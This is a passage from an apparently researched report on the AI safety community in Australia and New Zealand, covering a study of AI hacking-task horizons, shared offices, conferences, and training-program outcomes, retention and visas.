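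In July 2025, Peters had put the best models' horizon at six minutes. Reaching 3.2 hours from there takes five doublings, or at least one every two months between the two studies. That is much faster than the trend in either study, so part of the jump probably comes from the later study's better method.

The result also depends on how many tokens of text a model may process and generate on each task. The Decoder's *AI offensive cyber capabilities are doubling every six months, safety researchers find* reports that raising the limit from two million to ten million tokens increased GPT-5.3 Codex's horizon from 3.1 to 10.5 hours. At the study's recent rate of progress, an increase that large would otherwise take about ten months. The three-hour figure is therefore better for comparing models under the same limit than for estimating what a determined attacker could do.

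### The tasks were soon too easy

Joel Becker, who works at METR and had funded both of Peters's grants through Manifund, praised the study in comments on Lyptus Research's funding proposal. Becker wrote that the study had reasonable time estimates, didn't overclaim and compared favourably with similar work by UK AISI. But Becker's best guess was that the most recent models would succeed at all of its tasks so often that the tasks could no longer measure the models' abilities. Becker urged Lyptus to create "dramatically harder cyber tasks", then decided after talking to a colleague that it needn't focus on cyber tasks in particular.

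Saturation is a problem because researchers find a model's horizon by seeing where it starts to fail. If the model completes nearly every task, they can tell that its horizon is long but not how long. Peters agreed that the newest models would saturate the dataset if they had enough tokens.

UK AISI had the same difficulty with its tests. AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* reports that Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview completed the six longest tasks on every attempt, even with a limit of 2.5 million tokens. Those tasks would take a human expert 8 to 12 hours. Without the limit, models succeeded so often that UK AISI couldn't calculate a horizon.

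| Study | Success rate used | Reported horizon | Doubling time |
|---|---|---|---|
| *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* | 50% | About 110 minutes (o3, software tasks) | About 7 months since 2019 |
| Peters, July 2025 | 50% | 6 minutes | About 5 months |
| Lyptus, April 2026 | 50% | 3.1–3.2 hours | 9.8 months since 2019; 5.7 since 2024 |
| AISI, February 2026 estimate | 80% | – | 4.7 months since late 2024 |

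The studies used different tasks and limits, so their horizons aren't directly comparable. But they all show fast progress, and Lyptus's estimate for recent models is close to UK AISI's. That is a good first result for a new group of two or three people in Sydney, even though its measurements quickly went out of date.

Peters doubted that harder puzzles were the best next step for Lyptus, which lacked the deep security expertise to write them. He would rather hire professional attackers to test real organisations that had agreed to take part, then have AI models attempt the same job. This would show how models cope with active defenders, which isolated tasks leave out, but two professionals would cost around US$30,000 a week. Chalnev, meanwhile, was studying ways to train one model to describe what is happening inside another.

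### What could go wrong for the office

One of the two main risks Jay names for SASS is that members leave for other cities, mainly San Francisco, until too few experienced people remain to make the office worth visiting. Jay thinks this became less likely as membership grew over the previous year. But only about eight desks are occupied on an average day, so a few departures would still matter. If all three people at Lyptus normally came in every day, they would be more than a third of those present.

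The other risk is growing too quickly or admitting too broad a mix of people. Members lean towards technical work and take seriously the prospect of AI that matches or exceeds human abilities. Jay wants to introduce newcomers to these ideas, but worries that if too many arrive at once, the conversations will become shallower and experienced members will stop coming.

The office needs new members to replace those who leave, but it can take only as many as its experienced members have time to help. Growing from 10 members to 17 in ten months was probably manageable, but doubling from there might not be, especially because two volunteers run the office and one of them, Broeren, also helps run TARA across the Asia-Pacific. Jay hoped to hire a member as a part-time manager to take over some of the work.

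## How does New Zealand's community differ?

New Zealand has no equivalent of SASS, and its AI safety groups are newer, smaller and less technical than Australia's. AISANZ ran monthly meetups in Auckland and Wellington in 2024–25, but most of the growth since then has come from Christchurch, which those meetups didn't cover. According to *EA Summit*, organisers chose Christchurch for the country's first effective altruism conference in September 2025, which included AI safety among its topics. A meetup on AI risk started there around November, and the first national AI safety conference followed in July 2026.

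### One part-time organiser

Emma Humphrey, AISANZ's part-time New Zealand manager, is responsible for much of this. Humphrey's Sessionize profile lists a background in physics and maths and a decade in Melbourne, London and Edinburgh, including four years on AI projects for the UK Home Office. Humphrey says those projects dealt with problems such as deepfake detection and bias in hiring software.

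Humphrey also works for Nelson AI Sandbox, a charity that teaches people to use AI. In 2024, Scoop reported that the charity had one employee and 20 to 30 volunteers, who ran a shopfront in central Nelson where anyone could try AI tools. Its free courses for non-profits cover practical skills and rules for using AI, and have saved organisations thousands of dollars, according to Rātā Foundation's *Free grassroots AI training is changing nonprofits in regional NZ*. More than 200 organisations had taken part before the charity advertised more workshops in Nelson and Christchurch for September and October 2026, according to Rātā Foundation's *Nelson AI Sandbox*.

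The broad approach suits a country with no major AI developer, where most people who come to a talk will be using AI or making rules for it. It includes work far removed from alignment research, such as helping a food bank write better grant applications with a chatbot. AISANZ's funding proposal for the conference, posted on Manifund, quotes the government's 2025 AI strategy, which says the country's advantage lies in becoming a sophisticated adopter. However, an engineer who wants to talk about interpretability will find fewer people to talk to than at SASS.

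New Zealand also depends more on one person, Humphrey, who founded the Christchurch meetup, organised the conference and offered to manage a shared office. AISANZ found a new director when Kyriacos left, but it has named no other employee in New Zealand who could replace Humphrey.

### How many people are in the Christchurch group?

The Christchurch AI Risk and Ethics meetup gives local researchers a place to speak and introduces newcomers to the subject. On its page on the event site Meetup, the group recommends a free two-hour BlueDot course to beginners and links to a petition for the government to regulate AI. The page listed 26 past events by April 2026, roughly one a week since the group began.

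Some sessions are practical, such as a 75-minute workshop advertised on Meetup that invited people to find flaws in proposed AI safety measures ahead of the November 2026 election, then continue the discussion at a pub. Others are closer to research. In one online talk, Tania Sadhani was due to explain whether methods for estimating the likelihood of cyber incidents also work for AI systems, before a discussion of whether the methods could apply to existential risk.

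Humphrey's funding proposals contain several membership figures, which count different things:

| Figure | Date | What it counts |
|---|---|---|
| 350+ | About May 2026 | Members of the risk meetup after six months |
| 500+ | August 2026 | Members of the same meetup after nine months |
| 2,000+ | August 2026 | Members of technology groups that meet at or near the same venue |
| 2,500+ | August 2026 | The wider local audience for AI and AI risk |

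The first two figures are consistent with a group that started in late 2025 and gained 50 to 60 members a month. The largest figure probably adds the 500 people in the risk meetup to the 2,000 in general technology groups, including the Christchurch AI Community and Canterbury Tech. Anyone who belongs to two of these groups may be counted twice. Most of the wider audience didn't sign up for AI safety. For example, Meetup's *EPIC AI Conference* advertised workshops on AI coaching and meeting transcription, with safety as one of several afternoon topics.

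Even the 500 may include many people who clicked "join" but never attended. The conference proposal described the first 350 as "active members" but gave no measure of their activity. Six people had registered for Sadhani's talk when it was advertised, although registration was optional. Humphrey hasn't published the average attendance.

### Auckland and Wellington

Auckland is the country's largest city, but its discussion group is much smaller, with 23 members and no upcoming events when its Meetup page was saved in May 2026. The listed organiser is "Emma H.", presumably Humphrey, who lives in Christchurch. The group planned to meet for an hour each month. People would spend the first half sharing what they had learned from suggested articles or videos, and the second half on discussion. This format is easy for a volunteer to run because nobody has to prepare a lecture, but somebody in Auckland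 still has to book a room and turn up every month.

Students at Victoria University in Wellington have a general AI society called VicAI, which recently absorbed another group, Kiwi Neural Network. Safety and governance is one of its six areas of work, alongside research projects, education, events, sponsorship and outreach. Its website has an article on how language models could flood parliamentary committees with submissions, so members do discuss some of the risks. But VicAI is closer to the general AI clubs at Australian universities than to QuASI in Brisbane. No New Zealand university appears to have a dedicated AI safety student group.

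### The first national conference

AISANZ held the AI Safety New Zealand Conference on 4–5 July 2026 at EPIC, an innovation centre in central Christchurch. Humphrey reported 80 attendees. This was a good turnout, given that the first Australian AI Safety Forum drew almost 100 people in 2024 and Australia has about five times New Zealand's population.

AI Safety Australia & New Zealand sold weekend tickets for NZ$200, or NZ$100 for academics and researchers, and single-day tickets for NZ$120. A steering committee reviewed every application. It welcomed technical experts and people from policy or the civil service, but wanted to keep out sales pitches.

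The organisers planned Saturday for theory, with lectures, short talks and documentary screenings on subjects ranging from bioterrorism and model evaluation to productivity and bias. They planned Sunday for action, with roundtables on specific New Zealand problems followed by an afternoon program set by the attendees. The order suited a mixed audience, since a civil servant could learn the basics on Saturday before helping to plan a project on Sunday.

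The organisers of New Zealand's first AI safety conference feared it would be a "Christchurch-only" academic meetup without travel grants, so they asked for US$5,000 to bring 16 people from elsewhere. Manifund's *Where regrantors give* shows that Ryan Kidd of MATS paid the full amount in two grants in May. Manifund's *Travel Grants for New Zealand's Inaugural AI Safety Conference*, an earlier version of the proposal, named the intended recipients, who included postgraduate students, government officials, the head of security at the online marketplace Trade Me and a research engineer who tests AI models.

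AISANZ awarded 11 grants of NZ$500 each, covering a NZ$100 ticket and NZ$400 for travel. The money arrived only about 50 days before the event, and several candidates had other commitments by then. Some academics also had to pay their own costs first because of their institutions' reimbursement rules. Humphrey returned the remaining NZ$2,922 instead of rushing to spend it, and plans to include the grant application in registration next time.

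Six or seven of the 11 recipients spoke at the conference, so the grants probably improved the program. It is harder to tell whether the grants made the event national, because recipients made up 14% of attendees and Humphrey didn't report where the other 69 came from.

Attendees who answered a survey afterwards rated the conference 4.8 out of 5. All of them had made new professional connections, and more than 60% had made at least six. Humphrey reported that 85% thought the conference filled an important gap and made them more motivated to work on AI governance. She didn't say how many people responded, so these results could come from most attendees or from a small group of enthusiasts.

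AISANZ promised a more useful survey 6 to 12 months after the event, between January and July 2027. It hoped to find that the conference had led to:

- two research papers involving more than one institution, begun within six months
- a new academic working group at the University of Otago or Victoria University of Wellington
- a formal briefing on domestic AI risk for a major body, such as the Ministry of Business, Innovation and Employment
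- postgraduates moving into AI safety jobs in Asia or Oceania
- attendees taking a BlueDot or TARA course, winning funding or coming to later conferences.

The first three outcomes should be easy to check, because outsiders can confirm that a paper, working group or briefing exists. The others will be harder to credit to the conference, because someone who pays to spend a weekend on AI safety might well have taken BlueDot's free course anyway. Humphrey's final report on the travel grants, written around October 2026, doesn't mention any of these outcomes, but the deadline for starting the papers had not yet passed.

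AISANZ plans a second conference for March 2027. Humphrey asked Manifund to put the returned money towards travel for it, and was still waiting for a decision when she wrote the report.

### The proposed Christchurch office

After the conference, Humphrey tried to open New Zealand's first shared office for AI safety, also at EPIC. On Manifund, she requested US$18,900 (NZ$31,800) to lease a room of about 55 square metres, with 6 to 12 desks, for one year from 1 November 2026. The money would also cover utilities, cleaning and internet. The lease also included monthly use of a venue for up to 100 people. Nelson AI Sandbox would hold the lease and run a drop-in centre for the public.

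The rent works out at between US$1,575 and US$3,150 a year for each available desk, while SASS expected to spend about US$7,000 for each occupied desk in Sydney. The gap would shrink if some Christchurch desks stayed empty, but the space was still cheap.

Filling the office would have been harder. Humphrey wanted 12 paying members, or NZ$3,000 a month in fees, by 1 July 2027. Members would choose how much to pay, based on what the office was worth to them. Fees of NZ$3,000 a month would cover the first year's rent and leave about NZ$350 a month for coffee and other daily expenses. Two people had already agreed to pay NZ$500 a month between them, so Humphrey needed another ten members in the first eight months. SASS had added only seven in ten months, in a larger city with more AI safety researchers.

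Humphrey planned to close the office on 1 November 2027 if members didn't find it valuable enough. This was sensible because it limited a donor's loss to one year's rent and gave the organisers a clear test. If the office succeeded, they would sign a two-year lease and no longer need grants to keep it open. But unlike Kyriacos, who had named research groups that would work at SASH, Humphrey didn't name any, so a donor who wanted new research had less evidence that the office would produce it.

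The proposal had received no bids by 30 August. Humphrey's Manifund account still showed no money for the project on 23 November, three weeks after the planned opening. There is no public sign that the office opened, though she may have found money elsewhere, or a donor may have paid Nelson AI Sandbox directly. She had warned that spaces like this came up in central Christchurch only about once every two years.

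### Can a New Zealander train at home?

A New Zealander can do the first and third steps from home, through BlueDot and SPAR. A university thesis is another option. One student on the travel-grant list was writing a master's thesis at Victoria University of Wellington on how governments should prepare for advanced AI.

Hands-on technical training, the second step, is still the problem. According to Broeren, TARA considered Auckland for its second 2026 round, but there seems to be no public confirmation that a class ran there. TARA's Australian pilot had about ten people in each city. Auckland's discussion group had only 23 members, many of whom may not have been programmers, so TARA would have needed to recruit well beyond it.

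Even a class in Auckland would do little for an engineer in Christchurch, where the community is largest, because flying to Auckland for 14 Saturdays would be expensive and tiring. The engineer could work alone through ARENA's free materials. The Christchurch meetup might help them find a study partner, but it doesn't replace a teacher who can explain why their code won't run.

Humphrey's list of what the community lacks starts with a shared place to meet, followed by local jobs and awareness of existing opportunities. She says several AI safety consultants work alone from home. Newcomers can therefore learn from them only at meetups and the annual conference. A shared office would give newcomers more chances to learn from them, but it wouldn't create many jobs.

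Humphrey expects New Zealand to set up a government institute within one to three years and worries that the community won't be ready to staff it. *New Zealand academics call for AI office as fears grow* (Mitchell, 2026) reported in September that researchers in computing and law wanted a national AI office or institute. The researchers were sceptical that countries would agree to restrain AI development, and wanted New Zealand to focus on domestic oversight, clearer regulation and a stronger voice in international talks. They pointed to harms such as deepfakes and discrimination. An institute with those priorities would probably hire more policy and legal specialists than alignment researchers, which would suit many of the people Humphrey has been bringing together.

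## How many participants go on to AI safety work?

At least nine of the 21 people who started TARA's 2025 pilot had won a place on a fellowship or found an AI safety job within a year. That is the best outcome figure available for any program in the region. The Sydney fellowship has reported on five people, and there are no comparable figures for the meetups or conferences.

### What happened to TARA's first graduates

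| When | What TARA reported | Number of people behind it |
|---|---|---|
| End of the course, mid-2025 | One research program offer accepted; three part-time AI safety roles | 19 finishers |
| Six months later | 29% in further fellowships; 29% in AI safety roles | Not stated |
| Within a year | 60% in a fellowship or role | 15 graduates |

The end-of-course figures total four people, or 21% of finishers. TARA credits the three part-time roles directly to experience participants gained from their projects, a more specific claim than programs usually make when they report placement rates.

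The six-month figures are harder to use. In its call for 2026 applicants, TARA reported that 29% had a fellowship and 29% had a role, but not how many people it had heard from. The 29% can't be a share of the 19 finishers, because five of 19 is 26% and six is 32%. It would fit six of 21, five of 17 or four of 14. TARA also didn't say whether anyone had both a fellowship and a role, so the share with at least one could be anywhere from 29% to 58%.

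By July 2026, TARA had tracked 15 graduates, nine of whom had secured a fellowship or role within a year. This may be only a small change from six months earlier. If 14 people answered the earlier survey and nobody was in both groups, eight had done so by then.

TARA probably missed the target Kyriacos set in the original funding proposal, which was for more than 50% of participants to move into AI safety roles within 12 months. The 60% figure includes fellowships, which are temporary and often part-time. SPAR, for example, can be done for five hours a week alongside an unrelated job. For TARA to pass 50% among the tracked graduates, at least eight of the nine people counted in the 60% would need to have roles rather than fellowships. Passing 50% of all 19 finishers would take ten people, more than TARA has recorded in fellowships and roles combined.

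The target may have been wrong for this kind of course. TARA was designed to prepare people for programs such as MATS and LASR Labs, so a graduate who joins LASR Labs has done what the organisers hoped. But a funder who wants to know how many people TARA has added to the field needs separate figures for jobs and fellowships.

### How much can nine out of 15 tell us?

TARA hasn't reported what happened to the other four graduates or the two people who left early. The success rate depends on who is included:

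- 9 of the 15 graduates TARA tracked: 60%
- 9 of the 19 people who finished: 47%
- 9 of the 21 people who started: 43%

The two lower figures assume that nobody outside the tracked group succeeded. This is pessimistic, since someone busy with a new job might also ignore a survey. If all four missing graduates had succeeded, the rate among finishers would be 68%. The true rate is probably closer to 47%, because people with good news tend to be easier to reach.

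Luck also affects the result. The 95% interval for nine out of 15 is roughly 36% to 80%, which is the range of underlying success rates that fit the result reasonably well. If graduates of a course like this had a 36% chance of success, a group of 15 would still produce nine or more successes about one time in 20. If their chance were 80%, the group would produce nine or fewer about one time in 16.

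So if 45% of the next group succeeded, that wouldn't show that the course had got worse. The interval also accounts only for chance, not for the missing graduates.

Larger groups will make the estimate more precise. TARA accepted about 75 people for its first round of 2026, which finished in June. If it tracked 75 graduates and 45 succeeded, the rate would again be 60%, but the interval would narrow to 49–70%. One-year results for that round aren't due until mid-2027.

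### Why did two of TARA's figures rise?

The pilot report gives an average rating of 9.43 out of 10 and lists 79% of participants as more motivated. TARA's call for 2026 applicants instead lists 94% as willing to recommend the course and 89% as more motivated.

If the 94% is just the average rating written as a percentage, it may understate the share of participants who would recommend TARA, because an average that high is possible even if all of them would.

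The change from 79% to 89% is harder to explain. The 89% may come from a later survey with 18 replies, since 16 of 18 is 89% and 17 of 18 is 94%. That survey would have to be separate from the six-month follow-up, unless some people skipped questions, because no whole number out of 18 gives 29%. People may also have become more motivated after the course ended. Neither figure is clearly a mistake, but only the 79% comes with a count that readers can check.

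### The first Sydney fellows

The Sydney AI Safety Fellowship reports that three of its first five fellows now work in AI safety. A fourth co-founded an existential risk organisation that still exists, but the fellow has since moved on to other things. "Several" participants in the online second round also work in the field, though the organisers don't say how many took part. They have published no outcomes for the 2026 round.

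Three out of five is 60%, the same as TARA's rate, but the interval is even wider, from 23% to 88%. The first fellows also had nearly four years to find work before the organisers advertised the 2026 round, compared with one year for TARA's graduates. The organisers warn that AI safety has become much more competitive.

*Sydney AI Safety Fellowship Review*, Chris Leong's account of the first round, describes the two previously inactive fellows who, in Leong's view, accounted for most of the benefit. During or soon after the program, they spoke to the careers charity 80,000 Hours and to Effective Thesis, which advises students on research topics. They also attended a Stanford conference on existential risk and began applying for grants. Leong gave the more experienced fellows much of the credit for getting them involved.

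It is unclear whether those two are among the three who now work in the field. If they are, the fellowship may have changed their careers. It may have made much less difference if most of the three were already planning a move or a relevant doctorate.

### Papers, projects and a new organisation

TARA encouraged participants to publish their final projects. Some participants built tests of what models can do, including one on metacognition, or how well a model judges its own knowledge and reasoning. Another project improved Neuronpedia, a website for exploring what happens inside language models.

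Six months after the course, two pieces of work from the project phase had been published, equal to 11% of the 19 projects. Kyriacos had wanted more than a quarter of the projects, or at least five, to be good enough to publish. But participants had little time, and good work sometimes stays in a code repository. A project is also useful if it helps someone get a job, even if few people read it.

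The most substantial research by a TARA graduate is the Lyptus Research study of AI hacking ability, whose first author is Jack Payne. Payne had also trained elsewhere, so it is hard to say how much the course contributed to the study.

### One person can count as several successes

Payne completed TARA, SPAR and ARBOx while working as a machine-learning engineer, according to Lyptus Research's *An early-stage AI safety research group based in Sydney, Australia*, so all three programs can truthfully list Payne as a graduate who now works in AI safety. Some credit could also go to the shared office where Payne met Sean Peters, the founder of Lyptus, and to the Manifund regrantor whose money Lyptus Research says led to the group's formation. Adding up all these claims would count one new researcher five times.

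Zac Broeren, a similar case, took the TARA pilot, got into SPAR the same year and now manages TARA's technical program. Broeren could therefore appear in both of TARA's six-month percentages, but TARA hasn't said whether it counts its own staff. If Broeren is one of the nine successes, leaving out both the TARA job and the SPAR place would reduce the one-year rate to eight of 15, or 53%. The SPAR place should count, but a course that hires its own graduates should disclose this when it reports how many found work.

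Some participants in overseas programs also do more than one fellowship. Christopher Clay's *Where do AI Safety Fellows go?* covers 647 current and former fellows from nine programs, including MATS. Of these, 139 (21.5%) had done at least one other fellowship. The real overlap is probably higher, because Clay relied on LinkedIn profiles and thought people were less likely to list less selective programs.

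Other groups can also claim some credit for a participant's move into AI safety work. *The case for AI safety capacity-building work*, by a member of the Coefficient Giving team that funds such programs, describes a 2023 survey of 329 people who worked on catastrophic risks or seemed likely to. Each could name up to four main influences on their career. Respondents named university groups 82 times, 80,000 Hours 66 times and effective altruism conferences 38 times, and the same person could be counted in all three totals. The survey probably favours funded programs, since some respondents came through organisations that do this kind of work and the funder asked the questions.

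The post also tells the story of Ryan Kidd, who now helps run MATS and who paid for TARA's pilot. He helped organise the effective altruism student group at the University of Queensland in Brisbane while studying for a physics doctorate, so the group can be credited with a small part in his career.

### What would they have done without the course?

TARA's 19 finishers estimated, on average, that they would have had a 41.8% chance of getting through ARENA's curriculum alone. This is the closest thing TARA has to a counterfactual figure. If these estimates are accurate, about eight would have finished without the course, and the other 11 finished because of it.

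Individual estimates varied widely around the average. Nine people put their chances at 30% or lower, so the other ten averaged at least 52%. A fixed Saturday class with a partner may have been essential for the first group, while many of the others might have managed with a study group and a deadline.

These answers are reasonable evidence that the format helped people finish, but much weaker evidence about its effect on their careers. Someone who would never have finished the exercises alone might still have joined SPAR, gone to ARENA or found a job that didn't require the exercises. Another participant might have finished alone but, without the program, never met the person who told them about a job. The question also covered the whole ARENA curriculum, while TARA taught only part of it.

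Placement figures can overstate a course's effect, as ARENA's eighth round shows. By the last day, six of its 26 finishers had full-time AI safety jobs lined up and another six were in the middle of a hiring process. But ARENA reports that all six jobs were confirmed before the course began, and it credits only two of the hiring processes to participants' time at the course and the London office. So 12 of the 26 (46%) had a job or were being considered for one, but ARENA could point to a direct effect for only two (8%). Counting only those two is more honest than claiming all 12, though it gives a low estimate of ARENA's influence because eight more participants were still applying.

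Payne and Broeren, the TARA graduates with public biographies, were already involved in the community, so they may well have entered the field without TARA, though perhaps later. They also may not be typical of TARA graduates, because people already involved are more likely to have public biographies.

TARA could easily collect better evidence by looking up how many of the 25 applicants it turned down, out of 46, now work in AI safety. If five of them had found a role or fellowship without the course, for example, the rate would be 20%, compared with 43% for the people TARA admitted. The difference would still be larger than TARA's actual effect, because the organisers presumably chose the stronger applicants. But if the two rates were close, that would be a reason to doubt that the course made much difference.

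TARA could also ask graduates about particular outcomes. In its 2024 alumni survey, MATS asked whether respondents' publications would have happened without the program, and whether the program had sped them up or improved their quality. Of the respondents, 78% said their publication "possibly" or "probably" wouldn't have happened otherwise, while 10% said MATS had brought it forward by more than six months. People can misjudge this, but the question at least distinguishes outcomes the program caused from those it sped up.

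The course could be worthwhile even if its real effect is much smaller than 60%. If only the three part-time roles that TARA credits to its projects would not have happened otherwise, each role cost about A$15,400, based on the earlier estimate of A$46,130 for the pilot with everyone paid. Whether this is good value depends on what those three people do next, which TARA hasn't published.

### Could some graduates make AI more dangerous?

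An engineer who learns to build a transformer and train it with rewards can use those skills to study how models go wrong, or to help an AI company make its models more powerful (known as capabilities work). If faster progress leaves less time to make AI safe, a training course could do harm by supplying engineers for capabilities work.

Kidd wanted TARA to select for values partly for this reason, and had already answered the same worry about MATS in *How MATS addresses "mass movement building" concerns* (2023). Most MATS fellows were graduate students in technical subjects who would probably have worked in AI anyway. MATS advertised mainly through AI safety channels, expected applicants to know the main arguments about AI risk, and paid less than an industry internship, all of which would put off someone who just wanted a career in AI. Kidd also argued that one extra safety researcher was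 worth five to ten extra capabilities researchers, partly because safety had more easy, useful work left to do. On that view, MATS could lose a few people to capabilities work in each round and still do much more good than harm.

A commenter on *The case for AI safety capacity-building work* imagined a world with 10,000 capabilities researchers and 1,000 safety researchers. If a program added 500 people to each group, the ratio would improve from 10:1 to 7:1. The improvement is reassuring only if the ratio matters more than the speed of progress, because the extra capabilities researchers would still bring powerful AI closer.

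Another commenter pointed out that DeepMind, OpenAI and Anthropic all grew partly out of efforts to get people working on existential risk. If those efforts are blamed for the companies, they may have done more harm than good so far. The post's author replied that the efforts should then also get credit for the wider movement concerned with catastrophic risks, and that AI now attracts so much outside money and interest that training programs are unlikely to speed it up much. The second point is the stronger one for a small course in Australia like TARA, since the major AI companies don't depend on its graduates to train their next models.

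Estimates of how many people end up in capabilities work vary. In MATS's 2024 survey, one of 72 respondents (1.4%) said they worked on capabilities. Clay estimated that about 4.5% of fellows worked at leading AI companies outside the safety teams, although some of them may work in areas such as policy or operations. In the comments on the Coefficient Giving post, someone from MATS said that eight alumni worked in safety for every one in capabilities, which means about 11% of alumni in either field worked in capabilities. Some jobs also involve both, such as that of a MATS graduate who described their work as "Alignment and pretraining at Anthropic".

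TARA hasn't published how many of its participants go on to AI safety work. ARENA treats an applicant's likelihood of choosing safety over general AI development as one of its two main criteria, and deliberately advertises in fairly narrow channels. TARA's organisers wanted to market the course more broadly so they could be more selective. That could work, but it would also reach more people who only want free machine-learning training. Interviews would help a little to screen them out, though a determined applicant can learn what the interviewers want to hear.

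With 21 participants, this is a small risk, but it would matter more if TARA reached its ambition of training 1,000 people a year. If they all went into either safety or capabilities work at MATS's ratio of eight to one, about 110 a year would go into capabilities. TARA could start by asking graduates which kind of work they do, as MATS has.

### How do the larger fellowships compare?

| Program | People followed | Reported success | What counted as success |
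|---|---|---|---|
| TARA, 2025 | 15 of 19 graduates | 60% | Securing a fellowship or role within a year |
| Sydney fellowship, 2022 | All 5 fellows | 60% | Working in AI safety nearly four years later |
| ARENA, eighth round, 2026 | All 26 finishers | 23% | Having a full-time job lined up by the last day |
| MATS, first four programs | 72 alumni, a 46% response rate | 78% | Doing alignment work, employed or independent |
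| Clay's nine fellowships | 647 public profiles | About 80% | Working in AI safety, in Clay's judgement |

MATS has more recently given figures of 75% and about 80% for the share of its alumni who go on to AI safety work, so its 2024 survey results weren't unusual. But 29% of the respondents to that survey were doing independent research, which can mean anything from a well-funded project to a gap between jobs. Only 49% were working or interning at an organisation.

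MATS also had a lower response rate than TARA. If none of the MATS alumni who didn't answer the 2024 survey were doing alignment work, the program's success rate would fall from 78% to about 36%. The same assumption lowers TARA's rate among finishers from 60% to 47%. MATS probably has the better record, since so many of its alumni are known to work in the field, but the usual comparison of 80% with 60% doesn't account for how many participants in each program didn't respond.

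Selection explains some of the remaining difference. MATS reports that about 2,200 people applied for summer 2026 and that it made roughly 120 offers, or one for every 18 applicants. TARA admitted nearly half of its applicants in 2025. A program as selective as MATS will have impressive alumni even if it teaches them very little. TARA's participants were also a selected group, since they had all agreed to give up 14 Saturdays and pay a bond.

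The larger fellowships also offer things that a Saturday course can't easily provide. When MATS asked alumni in 2025 how it had helped them, 32 mentioned better research or technical skills, 30 a stronger résumé, 24 professional connections and 21 a reference from their mentor. TARA can teach the skills, but its graduates don't get the equivalent of a reference from a researcher who has supervised them for three months, which is one reason they may need a fellowship before they can get a job.

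Later graduates may also do less well than the 2025 results suggest. ARENA's applications rose from about 370 to 571 between its seventh and eighth rounds, so competition for the next step is growing as TARA trains more people. One commenter on the Coefficient Giving post guessed that half of those who start on AI safety in the next year will never catch up with AI systems as researchers. The post's author was less worried, having seen many people do useful work within a year of getting involved. A software engineer who spends 14 Saturdays at TARA and then three months on a fellowship would spend most of that year training.

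## Do they stay in the region or leave?

No training program in Australia or New Zealand appears to publish where its graduates live, so nobody can calculate a retention rate. Broeren's July 2026 figure for TARA, nine of 15 tracked graduates in a fellowship or role within a year, doesn't show where those graduates were based. TARA's earlier six-month follow-up listed SPAR and LASR Labs as examples of fellowships graduates had won. SPAR is remote and LASR Labs is in London, so a graduate counted as having won a fellowship could have stayed in the region or left.

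Data from the overseas fellowships doesn't show whether people stay in the region either. MATS's 2025 survey of 123 alumni reported what kind of organisation they worked for, whether they had published and whether they had won funding, but not their country. MATS's *How has the applicant pool changed across cohorts?* covers applicants' education and whether they were still enrolled, but not where they came from.

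TARA's pilot provides limited evidence. *Widening AI safety's talent pipeline by meeting people where they are* (Gardner-Challis and Castaing, 2025) attributes three part-time AI safety roles to participants' projects. Few people would emigrate for part-time work, so the participants who took them probably stayed where they were, at least at first.

### How many Australians have been through MATS?

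Ryan Kidd has given the only count of Australians in a major overseas program. In a late 2024 comment on Kyriacos's TARA proposal, he estimated that MATS had accepted about 12, or some 4% of its alumni, which implies about 300 alumni at the time. MATS later put its total at 446 fellows but didn't give a newer figure for Australians. There would be about 18 if their share stayed at 4%, while their share would have fallen to 2.7% if no more got in.

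Kidd didn't define "Australian", which could mean a citizen, someone who grew up there or a foreigner at an Australian university. He also didn't estimate how many of the 12 returned to Australia afterwards. At least a few MATS alumni work in Sydney, including Slava Chalnev of Lyptus Research. Sydney AI Safety Space reports that several use its office. Some of these alumni may not be among Kidd's 12, so dividing their number by 12 wouldn't give a return rate.

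### Jobs, mentors and pay

Access to mentors is often the first reason to leave. Kidd has described mentors as scarce, and argued that without a program like MATS, junior researchers would realistically have to get funding and move to a research hub in the hope of finding one. Nobody in Brisbane or Christchurch can offer a list of mentors comparable to the one MATS advertised for its autumn 2026 round, which had mentors from Anthropic, Google DeepMind, OpenAI and Redwood Research, a Berkeley non-profit that works on AI control.

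Working with a mentor abroad can also lead to a job there. Someone who spends three months in Berkeley meets people who are hiring and can ask a supervisor there for a reference. They may have given up a lease and a job in Melbourne to go, so returning home could be more disruptive than staying.

AI safety jobs pay much more in San Francisco than in Australia, at least at the top. In 2026, Lyptus budgeted US$50,000 to employ three people for two months, or about US$100,000 a year each, including superannuation and workers' compensation insurance. Lyptus based its salaries on those at Australia's AI Safety Institute, so the government probably pays something similar. Anthropic's 2025 advertisements for safety researchers in San Francisco often started at around US$300,000. Non-profits usually pay less than AI companies, and rent in San Francisco would take some of the difference, but an Australian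 who gets one of the Anthropic jobs can still save far more than at home.

Job security matters as well as salary. Lyptus had already run out of money when it asked for its two-month budget, and its founder, Sean Peters, had not been fully paid since February. An engineer with a mortgage might accept a lower salary to stay in Sydney, but not a job that could end in eight weeks.

### Which visas can they get?

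Kidd wrote in the same comment that Australians can get British and American work visas "relatively easily". The American visa he meant was the E-3, which is only for Australian citizens. Applicants need an offer from a US employer for a job that normally requires at least a relevant bachelor's degree. The employer files a form with the US Department of Labor, promising to pay at least the going rate, and the applicant takes the approved form to a US consulate. The visa lasts up to two years and has no fixed limit on renewals. Demand has stayed well below the annual cap of 10,500, so there is no lottery. Spouses can work too, which may determine whether a couple moves.

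The E-3 doesn't suit everyone entering the field. A researcher living on a personal grant has no employer to file the form, and a self-taught programmer with an unrelated degree may have to prove that their experience is equivalent to a qualification. The visa is therefore most useful at the end of training, once someone has a firm job offer. For a fellowship in Berkeley, MATS arranges a J-1 exchange visa instead.

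New Zealanders can't get the E-3. For an ordinary job at a US company they usually need an H-1B, which has similar job requirements but far more applicants than its annual cap allows, so most private employers have to enter a lottery. In September 2025 the Trump administration added a US$100,000 charge to new H-1B petitions for workers outside the country, initially for a year. Some non-profit research organisations are exempt from the cap, but the big AI companies are not. A New Zealand engineer with an offer from Anthropic therefore can't count on being able to start, unlike an Australian with the same offer.

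Britain treats Australians and New Zealanders alike. Its Youth Mobility visa lets those aged 18 to 35 live and work there for up to three years without a job offer. This suits people who want to do a fellowship before looking for a job, and they can use it to attend MATS in London, which doesn't provide visa support. People too old for this visa usually need a Skilled Worker visa, which requires a licensed employer to sponsor them at a minimum salary. Two other routes are the Global Talent visa, for people with a strong research or technical record, and the five-year Ancestry visa, for Commonwealth citizens with a British-born grandparent.

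Australia is also an easier destination for New Zealanders, who can live and work there without applying for a visa in advance. A person who moves from Wellington to Sydney has left New Zealand but stayed in the region. A retention rate for the whole region would not count that move as a loss, which matters because New Zealand has few people to begin with.

### People who left and people who stayed

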